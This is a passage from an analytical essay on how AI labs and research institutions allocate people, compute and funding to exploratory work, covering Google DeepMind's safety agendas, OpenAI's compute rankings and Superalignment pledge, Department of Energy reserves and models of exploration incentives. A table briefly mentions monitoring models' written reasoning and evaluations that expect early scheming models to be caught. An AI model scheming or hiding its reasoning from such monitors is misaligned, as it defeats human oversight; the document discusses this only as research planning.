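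When a lab has a roadmap, the easiest projects to argue for are those that fill a gap in it. Anyone proposing a project that contradicts the roadmap has to argue against a document that many colleagues helped write. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside guide to the lab's safety work, lists 30 authors for one of the roadmaps. But written assumptions are much easier to criticize than a leader's unwritten hunches, so a roadmap could also help a dissenter who is willing to challenge it.

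The team's work has moved closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar call the present period the "midgame" and write that the team now focuses more on getting safety measures into production. Shah had earlier told Wiblin that implementation had become harder than knowing what to do, and that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it".

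His reason applies to any lab with one main product. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements with a single set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It must follow instructions, respond quickly and speak many languages. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly damage any of these abilities, so the company can make only a few safety improvements to the model at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to change. No rule about proposals can remove this limit on pluralism, because groups studying different training methods will still be competing to change the same model.

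According to a footnote in the 2026 post, the team still aims to hire excellent people and adapt to them, but has less flexibility to do so because it has taken on more ongoing responsibilities. The post also explains that the team described its approach mainly to attract candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about it. It reports significant disagreement within the team over details and the best plan, and promises that anyone who objects will get a hearing. That protects dissenting opinions, but dissenting projects also need collaborators. If most new hires like the approach, the probability that a colleague joins a project against it may drop from something like 0.1 towards 0.02.

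The same writers admit a drawback to their approach. They prefer to work on much more capable future systems because they expect much of the work on current ones not to carry over. They write that this has probably made them late to valuable opportunities with current systems, such as research inspired by the persona selection model, roughly the idea that a language model learns to imitate many characters and that later training picks out one of them. Organizations rarely volunteer their drawbacks to job applicants, so this admission deserves more trust than the praise around it.

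Under the 2025 rule, anyone could have proposed such work earlier. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps those who tried couldn't convince Shah or find colleagues to join them; which of these happened isn't clear from either account. Either way, free choice of projects did not stop a widely held assumption from delaying a useful line of research.

Shah's rule also applies only inside his team, and a reorganization of the lab can redirect a group's work without anyone rejecting a proposal. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reported a major restructuring of the lab in August, after delays to its models and several prominent departures. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a separate responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to the organization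 that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company worried that the move would make the team less independent.

### Seven areas and their assumptions

In early 2025 the team had two themes, AGI alignment and Frontier Safety. Shah and Farquhar divide its 2026 work into seven areas. They state some of the assumptions behind these areas, and the methods imply the rest.

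| Area | What its researchers do | What has to be true for it to pay off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | Read models' written reasoning and watch what AI agents do | Hard tasks force a model to reason in text that people can understand, or other controls can catch what the text doesn't show |
| Deep alignment | Change how Google trains Gemini | Today's models resemble the ones that will speed up AI research |
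| Language model interpretability | Use models' internal computations to detect and explain behaviour | The internals reveal useful things that behaviour alone does not |
| Amplified oversight | Help weak overseers train stronger systems, for example by having AIs debate each other | People can make honest arguments win even when they couldn't find the answer themselves |
| Alignment evaluations | Give models realistic opportunities to misbehave | The first models that scheme will be clumsy enough to get caught |
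| Frontier Safety | Assess severe risks and prepare precautions | Tests give enough warning, and the company acts on it |
| Causal alignment | Develop theory about agents' beliefs and goals | Experiments on behaviour can reveal what an agent believes and wants |

Some of these count as separate approaches because they could fail for different reasons. If models stop writing out their reasoning, much of the monitoring work will lose its value, and the interpretability group is preparing for that case. The team added deep alignment even though it relies on current models being a good guide to some future ones, which conflicts with one of the team's stated principles. The interpretability researchers had moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, once their main tool, which shows that a research area can continue while its methods change.

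Another risk, a sudden jump in AI capabilities, is common to several areas. Shah told Wiblin that he expects AI to progress fairly smoothly for a given amount of computing power and labour. He also thinks researchers can look at what goes wrong now, forecast roughly the next year's problems and solve them with fairly normal research. If capabilities jumped instead, most of the practical work would suffer at once, though causal theory and some of the work on debate might hold up better.

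Listing seven areas may also overstate the variety of research. Shah and Farquhar don't give staff numbers, so causal alignment could be a side interest or occupy as much as a fifth of the team. Shallow Review divides the work differently, with separate entries for mitigations, engineering and loss of control.

### Who chooses at other safety organizations

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute with more than 40 staff, organizes its research in small teams called pods and makes many of its research choices when it hires. In its April job advertisement, *Research Lead* (2026), it sought people to develop and lead their own agendas. It listed five themes to staff, including applied interpretability and the risks of AI persuasion, and a "Bring Your Own Agenda" track for senior researchers with a strong vision outside those themes.

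Leads get this freedom only after a demanding selection process. According to *Research Lead*, candidates spend about 50 hours on it, including writing a research direction with a theory of change, giving a talk to the research staff and completing a five-day paid trial. A panel makes the final decision, but FAR.AI doesn't specify who sits on it or whether one enthusiastic member is enough to approve a candidate. FAR.AI also wants leads whose direction is strong enough to attract other excellent researchers, which is close to Shah's second condition. Successful candidates have considerable power, including a say over millions of dollars in grants to outsiders who extend the agenda.

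In *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI contrasts itself with labs that bet on a single direction, saying it explores several areas and scales up only those that show promise. It doesn't say who judges their promise, though that is the most important decision in a portfolio. Freedom there also depends on rank. Scientists mainly take over and speed up existing agendas, although FAR.AI invites senior people to pitch new ones. Forethought, which studies how society should handle rapid AI progress, makes a similar distinction in *(Senior) Research Fellow*. Senior fellows set their own direction, while other fellows support colleagues until they have developed one. Google DeepMind's 2025 rule was broader, since Shah described it as applying to team members generally.

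Redwood Research, a non-profit that now concentrates on AI control, instead assigns projects to its trainee fellows by default but is open to pitches, according to MATS's *Redwood Research*. This is sensible for fellows who stay only a few months and may not yet know which questions are worth asking. On its careers page, Redwood lists what it looks for in permanent staff but not who chooses their projects.

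Redwood Research's leaders have been more open about how the whole organization changed direction. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, now the chief executive, and Ryan Greenblatt, now the chief scientist, recall that in late 2022 Redwood was running a bootcamp on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that aims for detailed explanations. During a week's break, Shlegeris asked himself whether the approach made sense and became much more sceptical. Greenblatt remembers that they already had doubts, because their own results hadn't gone very far, published findings looked shakier than they had at first, and there was an easier method for most practical uses they could think of. By early 2023 they were looking for problems where some technique based on a model's internals would beat simpler ones.

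The leaders turned against their own favourite agenda within months, which a team with tenure in that agenda might never have done. This is perhaps the best argument for letting leaders decide. But the organization could have dropped a good agenda just as quickly. Shlegeris himself now thinks interpretability research is worthwhile for other reasons.

Shlegeris also believed that some Anthropic staff were frustrated with the company's interpretability work but kept quiet, partly to avoid undercutting colleagues or things the company had said. Greenblatt thought staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind found it easier to keep their own beliefs separate from the company's account, though he also thought OpenAI had serious problems of its own. Both are outsiders who had already become sceptical of interpretability, and their opinions concern what staff say, not who picks the projects. If they are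 right, though, this silence would reduce pluralism at the proposal stage, because someone who won't criticize the main agenda aloud is unlikely to propose a rival to it.

### Do flat teams produce newer ideas?

None of these organizations has measured whether letting researchers lead produces different research. The largest relevant evidence comes from academic science. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, examined how widely the authors of a paper share its leadership. They started from 89,575 statements in which authors of papers in four journals reported who had done what. Activities such as conceiving, designing, supervising and writing tended to go together, and Xu and colleagues counted people who did them as lead authors. Their measure is the lead ratio:

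L = number of lead authors ÷ number of all authors.

A paper with five authors, two of whom lead, has a ratio of L = 0.4, about the average in the statements. If a third of the five also led, L would be 0.6. Teams with low ratios are called tall, and those with high ratios are called flat.

Most papers carry no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to guess who had led and applied it to 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. About 79 percent of the authors it labelled as leads were leads, and it found about 79 percent of all the actual leads. The predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported ratios, so they captured about 44 percent of the variation (0.66²).

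Flatter teams more often wrote papers in the top 10 percent for novelty, meaning papers that linked topics that rarely appear together. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Supporting authors published more in flat teams, while lead authors published more in hierarchical ones.

Flatter teams also did less to develop existing lines of research. Xu and colleagues measured this with an index based on later papers:

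D = (B − F) ÷ (B + F + R),

where B counts the later papers that cite the paper along with some of its references, F those that cite it without them, and R those that cite the references but not the paper. If B is 60 and F and R are 20 each, D is 0.4. A high value suggests that the paper added to a tradition, since people still cite the earlier work alongside it. A low value suggests that it replaced some of that work.

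To separate the effect of the team from that of its members, they compared papers by the same scientist in teams with different ratios, and accounted for field, team size, career ages and funding. The lead ratio still predicted every outcome. In *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams*, a companion paper, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) report that it explained an additional 167 percent of variance for the development index, 121 percent for short-term citations and 17 percent for novelty. Since nothing can explain more than all of the variance, these figures must be relative to a baseline, which they don't give, and a 167 percent increase on a very small baseline could still be small. The figure is lowest for novelty, the outcome closest to pluralism.

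Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the causality is unclear. Comparing a scientist with herself controls for her permanent traits, but not for her reasons for choosing a particular team. She may look for equal partners when she has an unusual idea and join a large hierarchy to collect a lot of data, in which case the project shapes the team. Part of the link could also come from how Xu and colleagues built their measure, because the neural network estimated who led partly from career age, past citations and the number of earlier papers, and some of the outcomes are themselves citations and numbers of papers.

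Researchers still use the lead ratio. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of how common tall teams are in East Asian science, found that its results held under a different cut-off ratio between tall and flat teams. This makes the choice of cut-off less of a concern, but it doesn't settle the causal question. Regional differences in how scientists organize themselves could also influence both the ratio and the research.

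Xu and colleagues suggest that institutions could get some of the benefit without hiring or firing anyone, by reorganizing tasks so that junior scientists take leading roles. A rule that lets members start projects and recruit colleagues does something similar. But the lead ratio describes only the people who wrote a paper. A project at Google DeepMind could have five equal leaders and a high lead ratio, and Shah would still have had to find its theory of change convincing before any of them began.

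## Money and compute reserved for exploratory work

Even with willing members and a convinced leader, a team that has to compete with the main agendas for money and compute will usually lose. An exploratory budget sets some of these resources aside, in an amount the organization fixes before anyone knows which projects will need them.

For exploratory work, an organization can set aside a fixed share of its whole budget, a share of each person's working time, or a pool that middle managers control.

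| Form of reserve | Who can spend it | How leaders can take it back | Is it large enough to test an idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the budget | Whoever picks the projects, often the head of the organization | They lower the share, or count ordinary work towards it | Often, if the whole budget is large |
| Share of each person's time | Each researcher | They fill the week with other duties | Only if the test needs little beyond one person's hours |
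| Pool held by middle managers | Each manager | They shrink the pool at the next allocation | It depends on the size of each manager's pool |

The evidence comes mostly from interviews with executives, journalists' conversations with unnamed staff, and official accounts of a US government programme. These sources describe the reserves much better than they measure their effects.

### How small is too small

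Suppose a researcher thinks that a new training method makes models safer. Two training runs of the same method give slightly different results, because chance plays a part in training, so she has to run both the old method and the new one several times. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual level of significance, she needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

runs of each method, where δ is the size of the improvement and σ is the standard deviation of the results from one method. If the improvement is half a standard deviation, n is 64. If she gets only a quarter of that compute, she can do 16 runs of each, and her chance of detecting the improvement falls to about 29 percent.

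A failed small test is much weaker evidence against an idea than it appears to be. If one idea in five works, a failed full-size test lowers the chance that a given idea works from 20 percent to about 5 percent, while a failed test a quarter of that size lowers it only to about 15 percent. Leaders may well treat the two failures alike and consider the idea tried.

Small grants can still make sense as a first screen. A lab with enough compute for five full tests could instead run 20 tests at a quarter of the size. On average, four of the 20 ideas would be good, and the small tests would find 1.2 of them, whereas five full tests would find 0.8 good ideas. But 2.8 good ideas would fail their small tests, compared with 0.2 in the full tests, so the small grants help only if people treat a failed small test as inconclusive. Mark Chen says that failed bets at OpenAI still produce valuable write-ups,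 and these would be more useful if they included the test's chance of success. Some methods also have no visible effect until a model reaches a certain size, so a small grant would be wasted on them.

### Fifteen and 20 percent time

The manufacturer 3M has long let technical staff spend about 15 percent of their working time on projects of their own choosing, and Google has encouraged its engineers to spend 20 percent. Both policies are famous because of particular products. The usual example at 3M is the Post-it note. Google's founders told prospective shareholders in 2004 that staff had used this time to build the first versions of Google News and an advertising product.

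These examples show that free time can lead to something valuable, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many hours staff used and how many projects produced nothing useful. It would also help to know whether the same people would have developed the same products under ordinary rules. No published study seems to compare similar staff at either company with and without the free time.

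Letting researchers spend 20 percent of their time on their own projects supports less work than the anecdotes suggest. At one day a week, a project that needs a year of full-time work would take one person five years. Five people could finish it in a year if they all gave it their free day, but the project would then depend on recruiting colleagues, much as it did at Google DeepMind. The free day also doesn't come with compute. It is probably enough time to build a crude monitoring tool and try it on existing records, but a researcher with a new training method would still have to ask someone for machines.

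A manager can also take back the free day without cancelling the policy. If the main project grows to fill 38 hours of a 40-hour week, only two hours remain for exploratory work. Researchers may also give up the time willingly. The Decoder reported that Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI until January 2026, argues that pay in AI is now so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs, so they chase short-term wins. Researchers who think this way would spend a free day on the main agenda.

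Free time is useful at the proposal stage because it lets a researcher begin before anyone else has agreed that the idea is good.

### OpenAI's ranking and its pools

At OpenAI, Chen and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, decide where most of the research compute goes. Every one to two months, they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them, Chen said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview. The research organization had about 500 people at the time. Chen wants everyone to know the core priorities, and he conveys them partly through how much compute each project gets. Other work can exist, but it has to be "clearly number two." He said the hardest decisions are about projects that OpenAI "just can't fund right now." He also said that people get very creative in trying to make backroom deals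 for GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

Even if Chen and Pachocki spent three full days on each ranking, they would have less than five minutes per project. As with the consultancy's overloaded panels, this probably puts novel projects at a disadvantage, because an unfamiliar premise probably takes longer than that to explain.

Frequent rankings also give leaders many chances to take compute back. If a project outside the roadmap has a 90 percent chance of keeping its compute at each ranking, its chance of keeping it for a year is about 53 percent with rankings every two months (0.9⁶) and about 28 percent with monthly rankings (0.9¹²). But frequent rankings also let a good new idea get compute within weeks, while under an annual budget it might have to wait until the following year.

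In June 2026, Chen said in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that OpenAI was focusing its bets and doing "a little bit more directive compute allocation." The three main research branches work on pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), and alignment and post-training. With three to five main bets each, they would have nine to 15 in total. Leaders give these bets large amounts of compute. But Chen said he doesn't like to micromanage, so managers also get flexible pools that they can use for whatever they believe in or to adjust the allocations from above.

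Of everything in this system, the pools are most likely to help a project that Chen and Pachocki rank low, because they add people who can approve it and who control the resources it needs. But dividing a reserve among more managers makes each pool smaller. Suppose a lab has 60 units of compute in reserve, a proper test of an idea takes 10, and each manager would support the idea with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

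| Managers with a pool | Size of each pool | Managers who must agree | Chance that the idea gets its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 5 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.21 |

The idea has the best chance of a proper test when each manager's pool is just large enough to pay for one. Splitting the money among fewer managers leaves fewer people who might fund the idea, while splitting it among more means that several must agree to combine their pools. If the managers all think alike, however, every chance in the table falls to 0.10. Chen doesn't say how large OpenAI's pools are, or how often managers use them for work that he and Pachocki would have refused.

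### What OpenAI counts as exploration

Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the final model. He said the company is always looking for the next paradigm and does not try to replicate other labs' results.

Two months later, in February 2026, the Financial Times published a very different account, citing ten current and former employees. The Irish Times carried it as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. It reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. According to several people close to the company, those who didn't work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to validate their research. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One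 person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other kinds of research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets."

Chen rejected this, saying that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects on questions beyond any single product.

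Both accounts could be true if most of the exploration is within the leaders' roadmap. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of research compute and uses 40 to train the models it releases and 60 for experiments. Of those 60, 54 go to new ways to train and scale language models, and six go to 100 small projects on other subjects. Exploration would then receive most of the compute, as Chen said, and OpenAI would have plenty of bottom-up projects. But each project outside the roadmap would get 0.06 units, and its researchers would be right to say they couldn't test anything.

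These numbers are invented, but Chen's descriptions fit the pattern. He said the ranking has to keep "the core roadmap in focus," and he described the new bets in each branch as ways to unlock different scaling properties or more aggressive scaling. These bets are real exploration, since nobody knows in advance which will work, and some may fail for different reasons. But a researcher who doubts that scaled-up language models are the right path would find little of this work relevant to her question.

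A shift in priorities between the two accounts may also explain part of the disagreement. Chen made his first claim shortly after Google released its Gemini 3 model, and in December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. However, Chen made a similar claim in his reply to the Financial Times.

Neither side gave figures. The employees were unnamed, and people who have left over a decision may not be the fairest judges of it, while Chen has an obvious interest in making OpenAI attractive to researchers. The shortage extends beyond OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), established AI labs often complain that they lack the data-centre capacity for blue-sky research. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish the share of compute that goes to projects whose premises conflict with the roadmap, not just the total for exploration.

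### The dispute between Tworek and Pachocki

Tworek's departure shows what can happen to a senior researcher whose idea is outside the roadmap. According to the notes to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, he joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and worked on its reasoning models from their early stages. Leaders kept the reasoning project going, though it was unpopular, until it succeeded. He then wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to learn from new data over time without losing what it has already learned.

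People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leadership rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Pachocki disagreed with his specific scientific approach and thought the existing architecture, built around language models, was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there.

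Pachocki may have been right. He didn't necessarily doubt the goal of continual learning, a model's ability to carry lessons from one task to the next. In June, Chen said that many people were working on it. He saw "many shots on goal" and expected one of them to work. If OpenAI already had several promising approaches, another might have added little.

But Pachocki was judging a proposal that relied on assumptions he rejected, so his refusal was poor evidence about its value. Track records couldn't settle the disagreement either, because both men had helped develop the reasoning models. An exploratory reserve is meant for cases like this, where two people with good records disagree and only an experiment could show who is right. It would have had to be fairly large, since Tworek was asking for staff as well as compute. As a vice-president, he may have had a flexible pool of his own. That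 isn't public, but if he did, it was evidently not enough.

He also describes a problem that a larger reserve wouldn't fix. The Decoder reports his view that rigid organization charts limit what research is possible, because each team has defined responsibilities and work across teams is hard to carry out. A project on continual learning could involve both pre-training and reinforcement learning. If each manager spends a flexible pool on their own branch, such a project may get money from neither.

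### A pledge that nobody could enforce

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly announced a much larger reserve. It set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the problem a fifth of the compute OpenAI had by then secured, over four years. Within a year, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

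Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got an ordinary allocation, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute for new projects between quarterly reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. Unlike the pools that Chen described in 2026, which a manager can use without asking, flex compute required the team to ask the same leaders who had set its budget.

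Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it had only 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, according to a later article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved its better hardware for profitable work.

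The wording was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the end. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. If total compute doubled every year, 5 percent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of the total a year later and about 0.6 percent after three years. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still upholding it. The announcement partly supports the claim about scope, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute, although it called the new team its "chief basic research bet".

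Without an agreed amount for each quarter, the team couldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, and nobody outside the leadership could make the company provide the compute. The reserve depended on Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for it. Most of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned and Sutskever stopped working at the company. One source disagreed about the timing and said that the problem had existed from the start.

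The promise did at least help retain staff, according to Leike, who told The New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool." An organization can get that benefit as soon as it announces a reserve, which is a reason to credit it only for resources that researchers have actually received.

### A reserve written into law

The US Department of Energy has a reserve that leaders would find much harder to take back. Its 17 national laboratories work on basic science, energy and nuclear weapons, and each spends part of its income on Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), which funds projects proposed by the laboratory's own staff. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) lists 2,648 of these projects, which cost $1.01 billion, or 4.25 percent of the laboratories' cost base.

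The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories before the department did, left them some discretion so that they would stay intellectually lively, respond quickly to new science and keep their best people. The department formalized this practice in 1985 and gave the programme its present name in 1991.

Each laboratory raises the money by adding a charge to its other work. The Department of Energy (2024) bases the limit on the laboratory's operating and equipment budget, including work for outside customers but not major construction or the programme itself. At a 5 percent rate, a $1 million study brings in another $50,000 for exploration. The reserve therefore grows with the laboratory's main work, and nobody has to defend it at each budget meeting.

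Congress sets a general maximum of 6 percent in the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025). For the national security laboratories, the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025) requires the department to provide them with at least 5 percent and at most 7 percent of its funds for their national security work. Congress moved these rules to a new part of the code in December 2025, but the 5 percent minimum already existed.

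The minimum may matter more than the maximum. In fiscal 2025 the three big weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, spent 5.6 percent of their combined cost base on the programme. The other 14 together spent 2.9 percent, and Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, spent only 0.74 percent. But the minimum can't explain all of the variation, because the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory spent 5.9 percent, and the weapons laboratories might have spent more than average without it.

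The projects are large enough to test at least some ideas. They averaged about $380,000 each that year, more than 15 times the average award at the consultancy that Criscuolo and colleagues studied. The average was about $716,000 at Livermore and about $108,000 at Fermilab. Jefferson Lab's *Laboratory Directed Research & Development* explains that the money can pay for experiments that establish a "proof of principle", but staff must spend it within the fiscal year and compete again for each further year. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute commits to its scientists for much longer.

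The law protects the size of the reserve much better than it protects unpopular ideas. Each laboratory's director selects the projects, and the Department of Energy has to agree to each one before work begins. *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), the department's new order on the programme, confirmed in August that directors have "broad flexibility" in running it. The programme's objectives are to keep the laboratories scientifically vital, help them respond to new challenges and develop their workforce. A director who believed in one approach to fusion could probably spend most of the reserve on variants of it and still meet all these objectives.

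Outside sponsors, who accounted for about 17 percent of the laboratories' cost base in fiscal 2025, also pay the charge. The laboratories therefore check that the projects are relevant to their customers' missions, in proportion to what each group of customers has paid. This is fair to the customers, but it may discourage projects whose relevance would become clear only if they succeeded.

### Why the laboratories' results are hard to read

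Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that exploratory programmes at the three weapons laboratories and the Nevada test site supported 1,659 peer-reviewed publications in fiscal 2025 (37 percent of the total), 130 patents (half), and 12 winners of the R&D 100 awards for new technologies (86 percent). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says that its programme contributes far more in publications and intellectual property "dollar for dollar" than any other at the laboratory. In fiscal 2018, that programme cost $98.2 million, or 5.9 percent of the laboratory's base, and yielded about half of the laboratory's patents.

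But most of a weapons laboratory's budget was never meant to produce papers. It pays for work such as maintaining warheads and running secure facilities. The comparison should be with other research that scientists could publish, and the result depends heavily on how much of that there is. At the three weapons laboratories, the programme took about 5.6 percent of the cost base and supported 37 percent of the papers. If other publishable research took

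5.6 × (63 ÷ 37) ≈ 9.5 percent,

then both kinds of research produced papers at the same cost. If it took less than that, the exploratory programme was the less productive of the two. For patents, the two would be equal at 5.6 percent. The laboratories' claim may still be correct, but dividing the programme's share of papers by its share of the whole budget can't establish it.

Selection is also a problem, because directors choose the proposals they find most promising, presumably often from scientists who would have published a great deal whoever funded them. A paper may also count as "supported" by the programme even if another budget paid for much of the work. And the laboratories that publish these figures want Congress to continue the programme.

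A laboratory could get a fairer estimate of the funding's effect by following proposals that narrowly won funding and those that narrowly missed it. The two groups should be of similar quality, so a later difference in their results would mostly reflect the money. This comparison would measure only productivity. To measure pluralism, the laboratory would also have to record, before each project began, whether it rested on an assumption that the director rejected, and later count how many of those projects changed the laboratory's main work.

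## Long funding terms and tolerance of early failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, usually commits to its scientists for five years or more. New methods tend to do badly at first, so a term this long can protect a project from being dropped because of poor early results, even if the total amount of money stays the same.

### Why extra time differs from extra money

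*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who chooses in each period between a conventional method with a known chance of success (exploitation) and a new method with an unknown chance (exploration). The new method initially seems less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but a single success is enough to make it seem more likely. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the conventional method.

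For example, suppose a safe method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 0.3 chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds only 10 percent of the time. In the first period, a team that tries it can expect

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

successes, compared with 0.50 from the safe method. If the attempt succeeds, the chance that the method is good rises to 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.79, and its expected success rate rises to about 0.735. If the team then keeps the new method after a success and returns to the safe one after a failure, it can expect

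0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58

successes in each later period. Trying the new method therefore costs 0.16 of a success at the start and gains 0.08 in every period after that.

| Periods before the review | Expected successes, safe method | Expected successes, trying the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.56 |

A leader who judges teams every two periods will favour the safe method even without any bias against the new one. At a lab that believes in interpretability, monitoring tools could lose out this way even if every manager were neutral about them. The team in this example follows a slightly crude rule, since it never drops the new method after a later failure. A team that did drop it would be just ahead after three periods, with 1.51 successes.

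More generally, if p is the safe method's success rate, q is the new method's expected rate at first and s is its expected rate after one success, exploring for n periods is worthwhile when

q ≥ p ÷ (1 + (n − 1)(s − p)).

For two periods, this is the same as Manso's condition. With the numbers above, the new method needs an initial rate of at least 0.40 over two periods but only 0.16 over ten, so a long horizon makes it reasonable to try much less promising ideas.

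Extra money doesn't have this effect by itself. If a lab doubles the staff on whichever method it chooses, both totals double and the safe method still has the higher total over two periods. The exception, which Manso also notes, is when several people can use the same discovery. Suppose one of three teams tries the new method, and all three adopt it if it succeeds. Together they can expect 3.08 successes over two periods, slightly more than the 3.00 they could expect if nobody experimented. But the experimenting team can expect only 0.92 of these, compared with 1.08 for each of the others. A leader who ranked the teams at the end would probably put the experimenting team last, even though it had done the most useful work.

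### Rewarding a risk that the manager can't see

In Manso's full model, the manager sees only successes and failures, not which method the researcher used or whether she worked. Ordinary performance pay rewards early success, which pushes her towards the safe method. The best contract for exploration pays nothing for an early success on its own and rewards later ones. Under this contract, a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

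The best contract sometimes pays the researcher for an early failure. In the example, the first attempt fails with probability 0.66 under the new method and 0.50 under the safe one, so a failure is some evidence that the researcher tried the new method. Two successes in a row have a probability of 0.25 under either method, so they are no evidence of which one the researcher used. Manso calls exploration "radical" when an early failure is better evidence of it than two successes in a row. Paying for failure also makes it attractive to do nothing, so the contract has to reward later success as well.

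None of this works unless the researcher believes the manager will keep the promise. If the manager can offer only one period's pay at a time, exploration costs more to motivate, and in some cases no offer is enough, because a bonus for early success encourages the safe method and a bonus for early failure encourages idleness. The manager may even have to promise to keep a researcher whom it would later seem efficient to dismiss. But the threat of dismissal also discourages idleness, so the model doesn't support guaranteed jobs in every case. It does support prompt feedback, since a researcher can't abandon a failing method until she knows it is failing.

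Manso writes that large companies find it hard to make such promises to ordinary employees because they often have no verifiable measure of an employee's long-term performance, so they have to rely on their reputation for tolerating failure. He recounts how Bank of America set up a central fund for experiments in 25 branches and gave the responsible team a target failure rate of 30 percent. In the first year, only 10 percent of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." Despite the target, the team apparently still expected colleagues to judge it in the usual way.

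Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated business under one of three pay schemes: a fixed wage, a share of all profits, or a share of the profits from the second half only. People in the last group explored more and were more likely to discover a better strategy. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, those on a fixed wage ended at the best business location 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who shared all the profits. This is good evidence about the incentive itself, because the groups differed only in how they were paid, but the game was short and participants didn't have to worry about their careers.

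### The Howard Hughes investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for the same effect in real careers by comparing scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Most Hughes investigators in the study had initial terms of five years, and the institute let them change direction freely. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project. Hughes investigators who lost their appointments received two more years of funding, while NIH money stopped when a grant wasn't renewed. The first Hughes review was also lenient. About 16 percent of investigators lost their appointments at that stage, and first-term output did not predict which ones. At the second review, about 28 percent lost them, and output mattered.

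The sample included 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 scientists in the same areas of the life sciences who had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability of a Hughes appointment from their earlier publications, funding, sex, career stage and type of laboratory. They dropped four investigators who were too accomplished to match with anyone and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, which left 417 scientists.

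The preferred estimate compares the change in each group's output after appointment. It weights each prize winner in proportion to p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability of appointment. A prize winner with a probability of 0.5 counts nine times as much as one with a probability of 0.1, so the comparison depends mostly on prize winners who resembled Hughes investigators. A simpler estimate makes the same comparison without the weights.

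| Articles published | Increase, preferred estimate | Increase, simpler estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 39% | 19% |
| Top 5 percent by citations | 55% | 34% |
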